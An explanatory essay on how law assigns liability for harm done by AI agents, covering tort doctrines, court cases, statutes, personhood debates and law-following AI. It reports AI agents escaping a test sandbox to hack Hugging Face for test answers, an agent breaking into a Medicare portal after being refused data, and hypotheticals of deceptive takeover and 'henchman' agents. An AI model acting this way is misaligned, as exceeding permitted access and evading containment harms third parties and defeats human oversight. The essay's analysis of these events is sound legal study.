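AI agents can already buy and negotiate on behalf of the people and companies that use them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that agents, like people, rarely have identical or completely opposed goals. Agents could find compromises that people miss, monitor agreements or mediate disputes. But the competition that causes a conflict also gives each side a reason to use agents for its own advantage, which may make the conflict faster and larger.

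*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns of "hyper-switching", in which agents constantly look for better offers and move to them. Suppose millions of savers let agents manage their deposits. Each agent would be right to leave a bank in trouble, but if they all reacted to the same rumour, they could empty a healthy bank overnight. Hyper-switching could also weaken the incentive in Salib and Goldstein's game, because an agent that can replace any trading partner in seconds loses little when one refuses to deal with it again.

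Courts and reputations could restore some of that incentive, but both depend on knowing who broke the contract. Software can copy itself under a new name, or pass its money to one copy and leave the debts with another. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI system from another. One possible answer is a public register that gives each agent an identity other parties can check, names a responsible owner, and requires a deposit. An agent that cheated would lose the deposit and its good record. Some agents would avoid registering, but banks and shops could refuse to deal with them. A register would be useful even if machines never received rights, because it would help victims find the owner.

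### Does integration need safe AI and a soft takeoff?

Sotala and Yampolskiy say integration would keep AI systems peaceful only if both conditions hold. Supporters of integration largely accept the second. Hanson expects peace only if machines gain power gradually and obey the law at each step. Salib and Goldstein's game applies only while machines are moderately powerful, and that stage might last only weeks in a hard takeoff.

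The claim that integration needs safe AI is too strong for the early stages. Salib and Goldstein designed their scheme for machines whose goals conflict with people's, and human courts and police could probably enforce contracts against a machine no more powerful than a large company. The claim becomes much more convincing once people need other machines to enforce the law, but even then only the enforcers would have to be safe. A society with enough reliable enforcers could tolerate some misaligned machines, as societies already tolerate some dishonest companies.

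This makes it hard to know when to grant rights. If governments grant them while people can still easily control the machines, they may help a misaligned system acquire money and computers it could not otherwise get. If they wait until the machines are strong enough to threaten people, each side may already expect the other to attack. Governments could begin with small accounts and simple contracts that they can cancel, but a machine has little reason to trust a government that can cancel its rights at will.

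## Who answers under existing law when an AI system does harm?

Courts can make someone pay for the harm a machine does without giving the machine any rights. Companies are already liable for their own acts and usually for what their employees do at work. The simplest way to apply human law to AI is to make companies liable for what their machines do in the same way.

In the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2017) proposed that an AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator and manufacturer. If his self-driving car hits someone else's, he argued, "'My AI did it' is not an excuse." The owner answers for the crash in this example, although the rule sounds as if it binds the machine.

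Etzioni preferred this rule to a halt. He thought slowing AI in the United States would be dangerous while China was competing. He also thought research was too hard to define for governments to regulate, so he wanted them to regulate applications instead, such as cars and toys. He regarded AI systems as tools with almost no autonomy, since a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go could not decide to play something else. Rules for applications alone would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

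### One accident under four doctrines

Suppose a bakery in an American city delivers bread with a suitcase-sized robot. The robot fails to recognise a woman kneeling to tie her shoe and knocks her over. She breaks her wrist, which costs her $60,000 in treatment and lost wages.

She could sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The bakery would be liable if it had sent the robot out with a camera it knew was broken. If the bakery did nothing wrong, she would have to show that the manufacturer was negligent.

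American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < chance of the accident × cost of the accident

If each robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $60,000 injury during its working life, the expected harm is $60 per robot. Leaving out a $20 sensor that would prevent these injuries is therefore negligent, but if the sensor costs $100, leaving it out is not negligent and the injured woman gets nothing.

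The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a person injured by an AI system has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, choosing not to build the system does not count as one, so the injured person may be unable to name any.

Product liability concerns defects in the robot. If this particular robot left the factory with a loose camera, the manufacturer has to pay no matter how careful it was. But if every copy of the software fails to detect kneeling people, the defect is in the design. In many states the woman would have to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is nearly as hard as proving negligence. American courts disagree about whether software by itself is a product.

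Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts apply it to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that they should treat the development of frontier AI the same way. An activity qualifies only if it is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, so operating a slow delivery robot would almost certainly not qualify.

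If it did qualify, the woman would get her $60,000 whether or not a worthwhile sensor existed. The manufacturer still would not fit the $100 sensor, because paying an average of $60 per robot for injuries is cheaper. But that $60 would become part of the price of robot delivery, so bakeries that gained little from robots would stop using them. Under negligence law, a careful company has no such reason to consider whether to stop the activity altogether.

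Finally, an employer has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. If a human courier had run into the woman, she could have collected from the bakery without proving that the bakery itself had made a mistake. A robot is not an employee, so this rule does not automatically apply. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that using an AI agent instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. A court that agreed could hold the bakery to the standard of a careful human courier.

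The choice of doctrine can decide the case. Suppose the bakery's robot hits a tenth as many people as human couriers do, but any courier would have seen the people it hits. A court that compares the robot with a careful courier will find that it failed, and the bakery pays. If the court instead compares it with other possible designs, it may find that the robot is the best available and that the manufacturer owes nothing.

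### How courts and legislatures have responded

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia used ordinary negligence law to hold the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket at the normal fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, though another page of the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

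California has since put a similar rule into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill's sponsor wanted to hold companies accountable after cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

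The robot's manufacturer therefore could not defend itself by saying that the robot chose its own path. The manufacturer could still argue that the robot did not cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a defendant can also blame other people.

Foreseeability will probably matter most, because a developer who is barred from arguing that the machine acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should not excuse a developer merely because the injury came about in a new, complex or obscure way. American courts already tend to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A manufacturer can foresee that its robots may hit people, even if it never guessed that a kneeling person would confuse one.

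The European Union considered two laws and adopted one. The other was the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

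The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the victim has shown that it is likely. The woman with the broken wrist would therefore have an easier case in the EU than in most of the United States. But the directive covers only people, not companies, and only death, injury and damage to private property or data, so it would not help a business after an AI agent had broken into its servers.

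### Crimes that nobody intended

Most serious crimes require both an act and a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A courier who takes a parcel from a doorstep and means to keep it is a thief. If a bakery's robot takes the parcel because it misidentifies it as part of its own load, the bakery must return it, but nobody at the bakery or the manufacturer meant to steal. Courts don't recognise intentions in a robot either, so no one can be convicted of theft.

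Ayres and Balkin would close this gap with objective standards, based on behaviour rather than state of mind. Where necessary, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a law requires a person to have acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had acted reasonably.

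They argue that the usual reason for examining what a person actually thought does not apply to machines. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his words were. Without that requirement, people might say less for fear of committing a crime by accident, but current AI programs have no freedom of speech to protect.

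Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone. A public figure who sues a newspaper for libel must prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A chatbot doesn't know whether its claims are false, so the same requirement could make its developer immune. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its answers. If someone asks a chatbot for damaging claims about a politician, true or not, and publishes the result, a court would still consider that person's intentions.

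Judging conduct by reasonableness instead of purpose works well in lawsuits over money, but it is harder to accept for prison sentences. An engineer, unlike a program, has liberty to lose and might go to prison for the program's acts. The standard could also make an ordinary mistake a serious crime. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying it only to companies and only to fines or damages. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill on securities law that would have made people liable for violations without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

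*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would then attribute that conduct to people or companies, without making the AI a legal person. These factors could help courts distinguish an agent that persistently looked for a way into a computer from one that crashed the computer by accident. A test of reasonable care might treat the two alike if the developer had taken the same precautions in both cases.

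### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that Hugging Face later confirmed that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and had reached five customer datasets. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

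Hacking is a crime under both American federal law and California law, but the main offences require intentional or knowing access without permission. OpenAI had told its agents to take a test, not to attack another company. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve OpenAI's results, prosecutors could have charged the employee and probably OpenAI too, because American companies are criminally liable for crimes that employees commit at work for the company's benefit. With an AI agent in the employee's place, prosecutors seem to have neither an employee nor a company to charge, unless someone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

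A civil claim for negligence fits the facts better. Hugging Face could have argued that a careful company would have contained the agents or noticed their escape. It might still not have recovered all its losses, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial harm in negligence cases. Product liability fits an internal experiment poorly, since the developer has not sold the product to anyone. Strict liability for dangerous activities requires a risk of physical harm, which would be hard to show for a theft of test answers.

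Hugging Face decided not to sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first known suit at the end of that month, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants a court to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

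LASST relies on California's hacking law, so it must address that law's intent requirement. It is suing under the state's unfair-competition law, which normally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, but it does not claim that any AI agent has hacked it. California's highest court has accepted that an organisation can sometimes meet the loss requirement by diverting staff time to fight an unlawful practice.

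Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Such an order would be a conditional halt for one company, imposed by a judge instead of a legislature.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He avoids much of the problem of intent by focusing on what the company did. In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions.

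California Attorney General Rob Bonta bases his case against OpenAI on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. The state argues that unsafe testing's potential harm outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the state wins, OpenAI might have to change its methods and give up profits.

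The fines alone might be trivial. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court also counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached. A court order on how OpenAI must test its models would probably affect the company more than the fines.

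OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a weak legal defence, because American judges have recognised since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless. Other labs' practices are still evidence of what was practicable. A court decision on the state's allegations could take years.

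Before these suits, Fourie (2026) observed in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that nobody had attributed such incidents to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. The plaintiffs are trying to do so, mostly by suing the company. None of the suits requires a court to decide whether the agents meant to do wrong.

### The Australian Medicare case

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent read internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tip-offs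 from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the agent's behaviour to climbing a fence after being refused entry. A human researcher who did this could hardly claim to have entered by accident, but OpenAI's instruction to the agent was an innocent request for information.

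Marles said in September that the incident "definitely" raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* said that the breach broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia has therefore not tested its hacking laws against an AI agent, and the breach may still have been unlawful.

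On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Officials will now consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent AI from causing harm. Britain already has a similar offence for bribery. If someone working for a company bribes an official to win it business, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors need not prove that its directors knew. An AI version would resemble Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, but would punish the company instead of an engineer.

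Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review recommended only that the government "consider" this, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

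Reporting matters for liability because a victim cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of this break-in 12 weeks later, and only because OpenAI chose to tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that such notices were voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring them.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

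Even a perfect rule about who pays does little if the harm exceeds everything the liable person or company owns. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. A company worth $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether its AI does $100 billion of damage or $100 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.

Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company running it can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50,000. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend no more than that to remove the risk, and it would pay nothing after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

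To correct this, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. A company would pay them after a smaller accident that came from the same kind of conduct as the catastrophic risk. In effect, it would pay in advance for disasters that it could never pay for afterwards. In the simplest version,

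punitive award = expected catastrophic harm ÷ chance of a compensable accident

If the conduct in the example causes a compensable accident one time in a thousand, the award must be $100 million ÷ 0.001, or $100 billion. Averaged over all training runs of this kind, the company would then face the full $100 million. But $100 billion is twice what this company is worth, so it would be judgment-proof again. How well the method works therefore depends on how common near misses are:

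| Chance of a compensable accident | Award needed | Most the company can pay | Average cost to the company per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $5 million |

Even the figure in the last row is a hundred times the $50,000 the company would otherwise consider. Weil concedes in the discussion of his summary that the threat would not deter companies enough if they expected few warning accidents. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could take control might cause no such accidents.

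Weil would also make the award depend on how far the best precautions against the small harm would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A company could prevent small accidents with measures that do nothing about the larger risk, for example by blocking the one website that its agents keep attacking. A judge or jury would need estimates of both this effect and the catastrophic risk itself. If they put the risk at one in a million and it was really one in ten million, the award would be ten times too high. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such probabilities have no sound basis, would presumably object to calculating damages from them.

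American law does not allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the accident had cost its victims $10 million, a $100 billion award would be 10,000 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. A statute would also warn companies in advance, while a hard takeoff would leave no time for the first cases to pass through the courts.

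Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should have the main role because it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they impose on others. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments have set up proper regulation. The Hugging Face case supports their caution, because it was the kind of near miss that Weil's method needs, but the victim did not sue. Very large punitive awards would encourage more victims to sue, but they would also give companies more reason to settle privately.

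Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for more dangerous models. A developer would then have to convince an insurer before starting a risky training run, which could restrain a company whose managers underestimate the risk or expect no warning accidents. But insurers can go bankrupt too, so their premiums would reflect only the losses they might have to pay. A $100 billion policy would cover a thousandth of the harm in a $100 trillion catastrophe.

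## Can a machine itself be bound by human law?

Air Canada lost its case after suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. A legislature could still put duties on machines themselves, in addition to the duties of their developers and users. It could make a machine a legal person, let courts punish it, or require developers to build machines that obey the law.

Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, legal agency and moral agency, which people often confuse. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties. Legal agency is the ability to change rights and duties by acting, for instance by signing a contract. Moral agency depends on inner motives such as intentions. A newborn is a legal person but cannot make a contract, while a company can make one whether or not it has anything like a mind. Legislators could therefore give a machine duties without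 deciding whether it deserves blame, although Fourie classes legal agency for an individual machine as "controversial".

### How a company can be a person

A company becomes a legal person when its founders register it with the state. It can then own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It is also responsible for its own debts. If a company owns $100,000 and owes $300,000, its creditors normally share the $100,000 and cannot take the shareholders' houses. But a court can make the shareholders pay if they used the company for fraud, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

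Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that lawyers have never agreed on what justifies treating companies as legal persons. On one view, a company is shorthand for a group of people who have agreed to act together, and an AI system has no such group inside it. On another, a company is a fiction that the state creates for convenience, so the state could do the same for a machine. Some theorists think that companies develop interests of their own, and they would presumably want evidence that an AI system had done so too. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

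AI systems can also do business without being persons. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that software makes for its user. Chesterman compares a mistake by the software to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer.

Some scholars have looked to Roman slavery for a model. A slave was property and could own nothing, but a master could let him trade with a fund called a *peculium*. If the business failed, creditors could generally claim no more from the master than the fund was worth. An owner could give an AI agent a similar fund, and people who dealt with the agent would know how much they could recover. Chesterman replies that modern law can already create such structures and that slavery is a poor precedent.

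Personhood can also rest on moral worth. When campaigners asked New York courts to free a chimpanzee called Tommy, the judges refused partly because a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties. Critics pointed out that infants, who are undoubtedly persons, cannot bear them either. Unlike Tommy, an AI system might be able to follow legal duties, but nobody has shown that it can suffer. Chesterman would reconsider if a system gave convincing evidence of consciousness.

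### The dispute over "electronic persons"

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most advanced autonomous ones might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

That year, the law scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected that owners would use such a person to avoid liability. Suppose a carmaker registered each self-driving car as an electronic person that owned nothing except itself. If a car crashed and caused $2 million in injuries, the victims could claim only the wrecked car, while the carmaker kept the profit from selling it.

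Creditors had faced a similar problem in 1985, when the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money. Britain's highest court later ruled that the council was a separate legal person and that its member states did not have to pay its debts.

A legislature could require every electronic person to hold enough money or insurance to pay its victims. But the carmaker would have to supply the money, and a law could just as easily require the carmaker to buy insurance in its own name. Personhood would add little except a way to limit the carmaker's liability.

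In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and related fields sent the European Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood for robots. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also wrote that a robot with the legal status of a natural person could claim human rights such as dignity and pay, and that one with the status of a company or a trust would need people to direct it. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

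### State bans and the company route

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids any government body to grant or recognise personhood in AI, as well as in animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have gone further by barring AI systems from owning property, managing a company or marrying.

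These laws prevent a court from gradually extending personhood to machines, but a later legislature can repeal them. In 2016 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already offer another route, by letting a program control a limited liability company. A founder would set up the company, sign an agreement that put the program in charge of its decisions, and then leave. The company would be the legal person, so a ban on personhood for AI would not obviously stop this arrangement.

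Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned that criminals could use such companies to avoid responsibility. Governments have since required many companies to disclose who owns them. But Brensing (2026) reports in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that no jurisdiction has passed a law specifically against companies formed by algorithms. Requiring every company to name a human who is answerable for it would deal with this problem more directly than banning AI personhood.

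### Graded and precautionary personhood

Personhood does not have to include every right and duty. The options Chesterman lists include reserving personhood for people and their institutions, and making it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines. A state could also let an AI system act for a person in a narrow field such as logistics, but never in its own name. An international charter could stop one country from recognising AI persons that other countries would then have to deal with.

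Brensing wants to try a bolder arrangement with two companies. An AI system would run an operating company from day to day, making contracts and holding assets. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and could veto its decisions or shut it down. Its articles of association would limit its purposes, and it would publish quarterly reports. Breaking criminal law would automatically suspend the AI's control. A pilot using a Cypriot company is under development.

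The argument for granting machines a limited status now is precautionary. Denying any status to machines that turn out to have interests may cause irreversible suffering, while Brensing expects that granting a limited status to machines without interests would mainly add costs and legal complications. But this comparison leaves out the harm that a misaligned machine could do with its legal powers. The human veto reduces that danger only while the person in charge understands what the machine is doing.

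Brensing answers the objection about empty persons by keeping the holding company liable and giving victims one obvious defendant. But the holding company would also have limited liability, so unless it were required to hold enough money, victims would still depend on a court to pierce the corporate veil. The pilot's spending rules are also odd for a test of safe governance. Half of the operating company's net profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, which could include campaigning for the recognition of artificial entities. Brensing, who runs an organisation called the AGI Rights Project, could therefore be funding a campaign to give machines more legal powers while still testing whether they can hold such powers safely.

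Personhood looks most useful when there is no owner to sue. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Brensing cites, call a system whose owner has disappeared an "orphan AI". If such a system controlled a bank account, anyone it harmed would need a way to reach the money. Maritime law already has a narrower solution than personhood, because a person with a claim against a ship can ask a court to seize it even if the owner doesn't appear. A legislature could allow the same for an orphan AI's accounts and computers.

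### What could punishment do to a machine?

In 2010 the law professor Gabriel Hallevy argued that criminal law could apply directly to an AI system that carried out a forbidden act and met the mental requirements of the crime. He also proposed adapting human penalties to machines. A court could delete the software in place of the death penalty or take it out of use in place of prison. A machine without money could do work instead of paying a fine.

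How well these would work depends on the purpose of the punishment. Deterrence requires a machine that can foresee the penalty and has something to lose. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each earn $100 a day, which the agent can use for its own goals, and one copy commits a fraud that brings in $50,000. Deleting that copy costs the agent almost nothing if another can start within the hour. Deleting all 1,000 would cost it $36.5 million over the next year, so even a 1% chance of that sentence would outweigh the gain from the fraud. To deter such an agent, a court would have to punish the whole model instead of one copy, but this would also shut down 999 copies that had done nothing illegal and leave their customers without a service.

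| Penalty | What it costs the machine | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Nothing, unless it has money to spend on its own goals | Nothing directly |
| A year out of use | Little, unless its goals are urgent | Crimes by the suspended copies for a year |
| Deleting one copy | The price of starting another | Very little if other copies keep running |
| Deleting every copy | Everything, if officials find them all | Further crimes by that model |
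| Retraining every copy | Possibly the goals it has now | Similar crimes, if the retraining works |

A developer can correct every copy of a machine under its control at once, which makes prevention easier than it is with people, although stolen or downloaded copies that nobody can correct make it harder. Neither difference is a reason to hold a criminal trial. A regulator can order a company to withdraw or repair a dangerous product without proving that the product meant any harm, and waiting for a conviction would only delay that order.

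Punishment also expresses condemnation. Victims may want a court to declare that someone wronged them, and courts already make such declarations against companies. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, accepts that punishing AI could satisfy some victims and deter developers and owners who would lose a valuable system. It still rejects the idea, arguing that other measures would achieve the same aims with fewer drawbacks. These include wider civil liability, new offences for people who design or use AI carelessly, and a rule that each system must have a designated responsible person. The paper also warns that treating machines as guilty would lead people to give them rights.

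The public might also blame the machine and lose interest in the managers who released it. Condemning the company avoids this, because its managers can feel ashamed of a conviction, and no one knows of an AI system that can.

### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing offences instead of punishing them. Developers would build AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal methods when carrying out legal ones. The paper calls a loyal agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". It might obey the law when it expected its employer to get caught, but would otherwise break the law whenever that helped the employer.

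The agent would be a "legal actor", which can act and owe duties but need not have any rights. The law already recognizes the reverse case, such as infants, who have rights but no duties. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that slaves are the clearest historical example of people with duties but no rights, and they reject slavery as a model. They also suspect that people will be strongly tempted to give AI agents rights once the agents matter enough economically.

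They argue that an ordinary tool cannot have duties because it cannot respond to them. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. But if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that AI agents are already subjects of law in a practical sense. Its example is a start-up whose founder hires only AI agents and then stops supervising them. An agent that uses patent databases to design a product will either respect other inventors' rights or infringe them, whatever its legal status.

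The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, who act on behalf of someone else. An employee may refuse an illegal instruction and is personally liable for obeying one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that these rules stop employers from benefiting while others bear the harm. An employer who could replace the employee with software not bound by them would escape this check.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) opposes applying these rules directly, because AI agents are "fundamentally software". It would instead use the rules to identify harms for engineers to avoid, including disloyalty and conflicts of interest. The two approaches differ little in practice as long as the developer has a duty to build the software well.

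O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for binding AI agents to the law when the agents work for governments. In one of their scenarios, a unit of AI agents hacks a political candidate's self-driving bus and steers it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. A human soldier would have a duty to refuse such an order, and many would fear prison if they obeyed. An AI agent has no such fear, and legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agencies to show that an agent obeys the law before using it in sensitive work. They are less sure about private companies, where a similar requirement could hold back innovation and limit personal freedom.

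A government could enforce the requirement in other ways. Courts could let people cancel contracts that an AI henchman had tricked them into. Official agents could refuse to deal with agents that lacked a certificate of lawfulness. Chips could be designed to run only certified agents, though the technology would need more work.

Crimes that depend on a person's state of mind are less of an obstacle when training an agent to follow the law than when judging it in court. For example, American law makes it an offence to obtain property with a statement that one knows to be false or is reckless about. A developer can train an agent never to make false statements when selling something, without deciding whether the agent can know anything. When a court needs to judge an agent's intentions, O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest looking at its instructions, training, past conduct and written reasoning.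 They caution that the written reasoning may not show how the system reached its decision.

### How would an agent judge an unclear law?

Suppose a travel company tells its AI agent to copy prices from a rival's public website. In 2022, a federal appeals court in California held that copying public pages probably does not break the main federal hacking law, but a trial judge in the same dispute later found a breach of the website's terms of use. Courts elsewhere might disagree. A law-following agent would have to find the relevant rules, decide how they apply, and estimate the risk that its plan is illegal. If that risk exceeded a permitted limit, the agent could ask a lawyer or offer to buy the data.

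The agent could apply the rules according to its own reading of them, but it might sincerely reach a conclusion that no judge would accept and then act on it in thousands of places at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule. When a case depends on unsettled state law, American federal judges similarly estimate what the state's highest court would decide.

O'Keefe and colleagues would restrict these predictions so that an agent could not treat a plan as legal just because it expected to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a presidential pardon. Prediction fails on questions that courts rarely decide, including many about the legal limits on the US president. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind federal agencies, and it is unclear whether Congress could require an agency's AI agents to ignore an interpretation that seemed wrong.

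Many rules leave even more to judgment because they require "reasonable" care. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of language models with human jurors. When judging negligence, both give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, which is quite different from Learned Hand's formula. An agent trained on such judgments might predict a jury well, but it would also copy the jury's mistakes. Some scholars at the workshop argued that AI should meet a higher standard than people anyway.

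The permitted limit on risk matters more for agents than for people because agents take so many actions. If each action has a 1% chance of being illegal, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will break the law ten times a day on average. With a limit of 0.001%, it would break the law no more than once every 100 days on average, but it would refuse much useful work whose legality was slightly doubtful. A sensible limit would probably be stricter for hacking than for parking violations. O'Keefe and his co-authors do not propose a figure.

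### How well do models obey the law?

A machine must know the law before it can follow it, and models have improved at this. GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, but O'Keefe and colleagues report that models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. GPT-5 later scored almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 earned several A+ grades.

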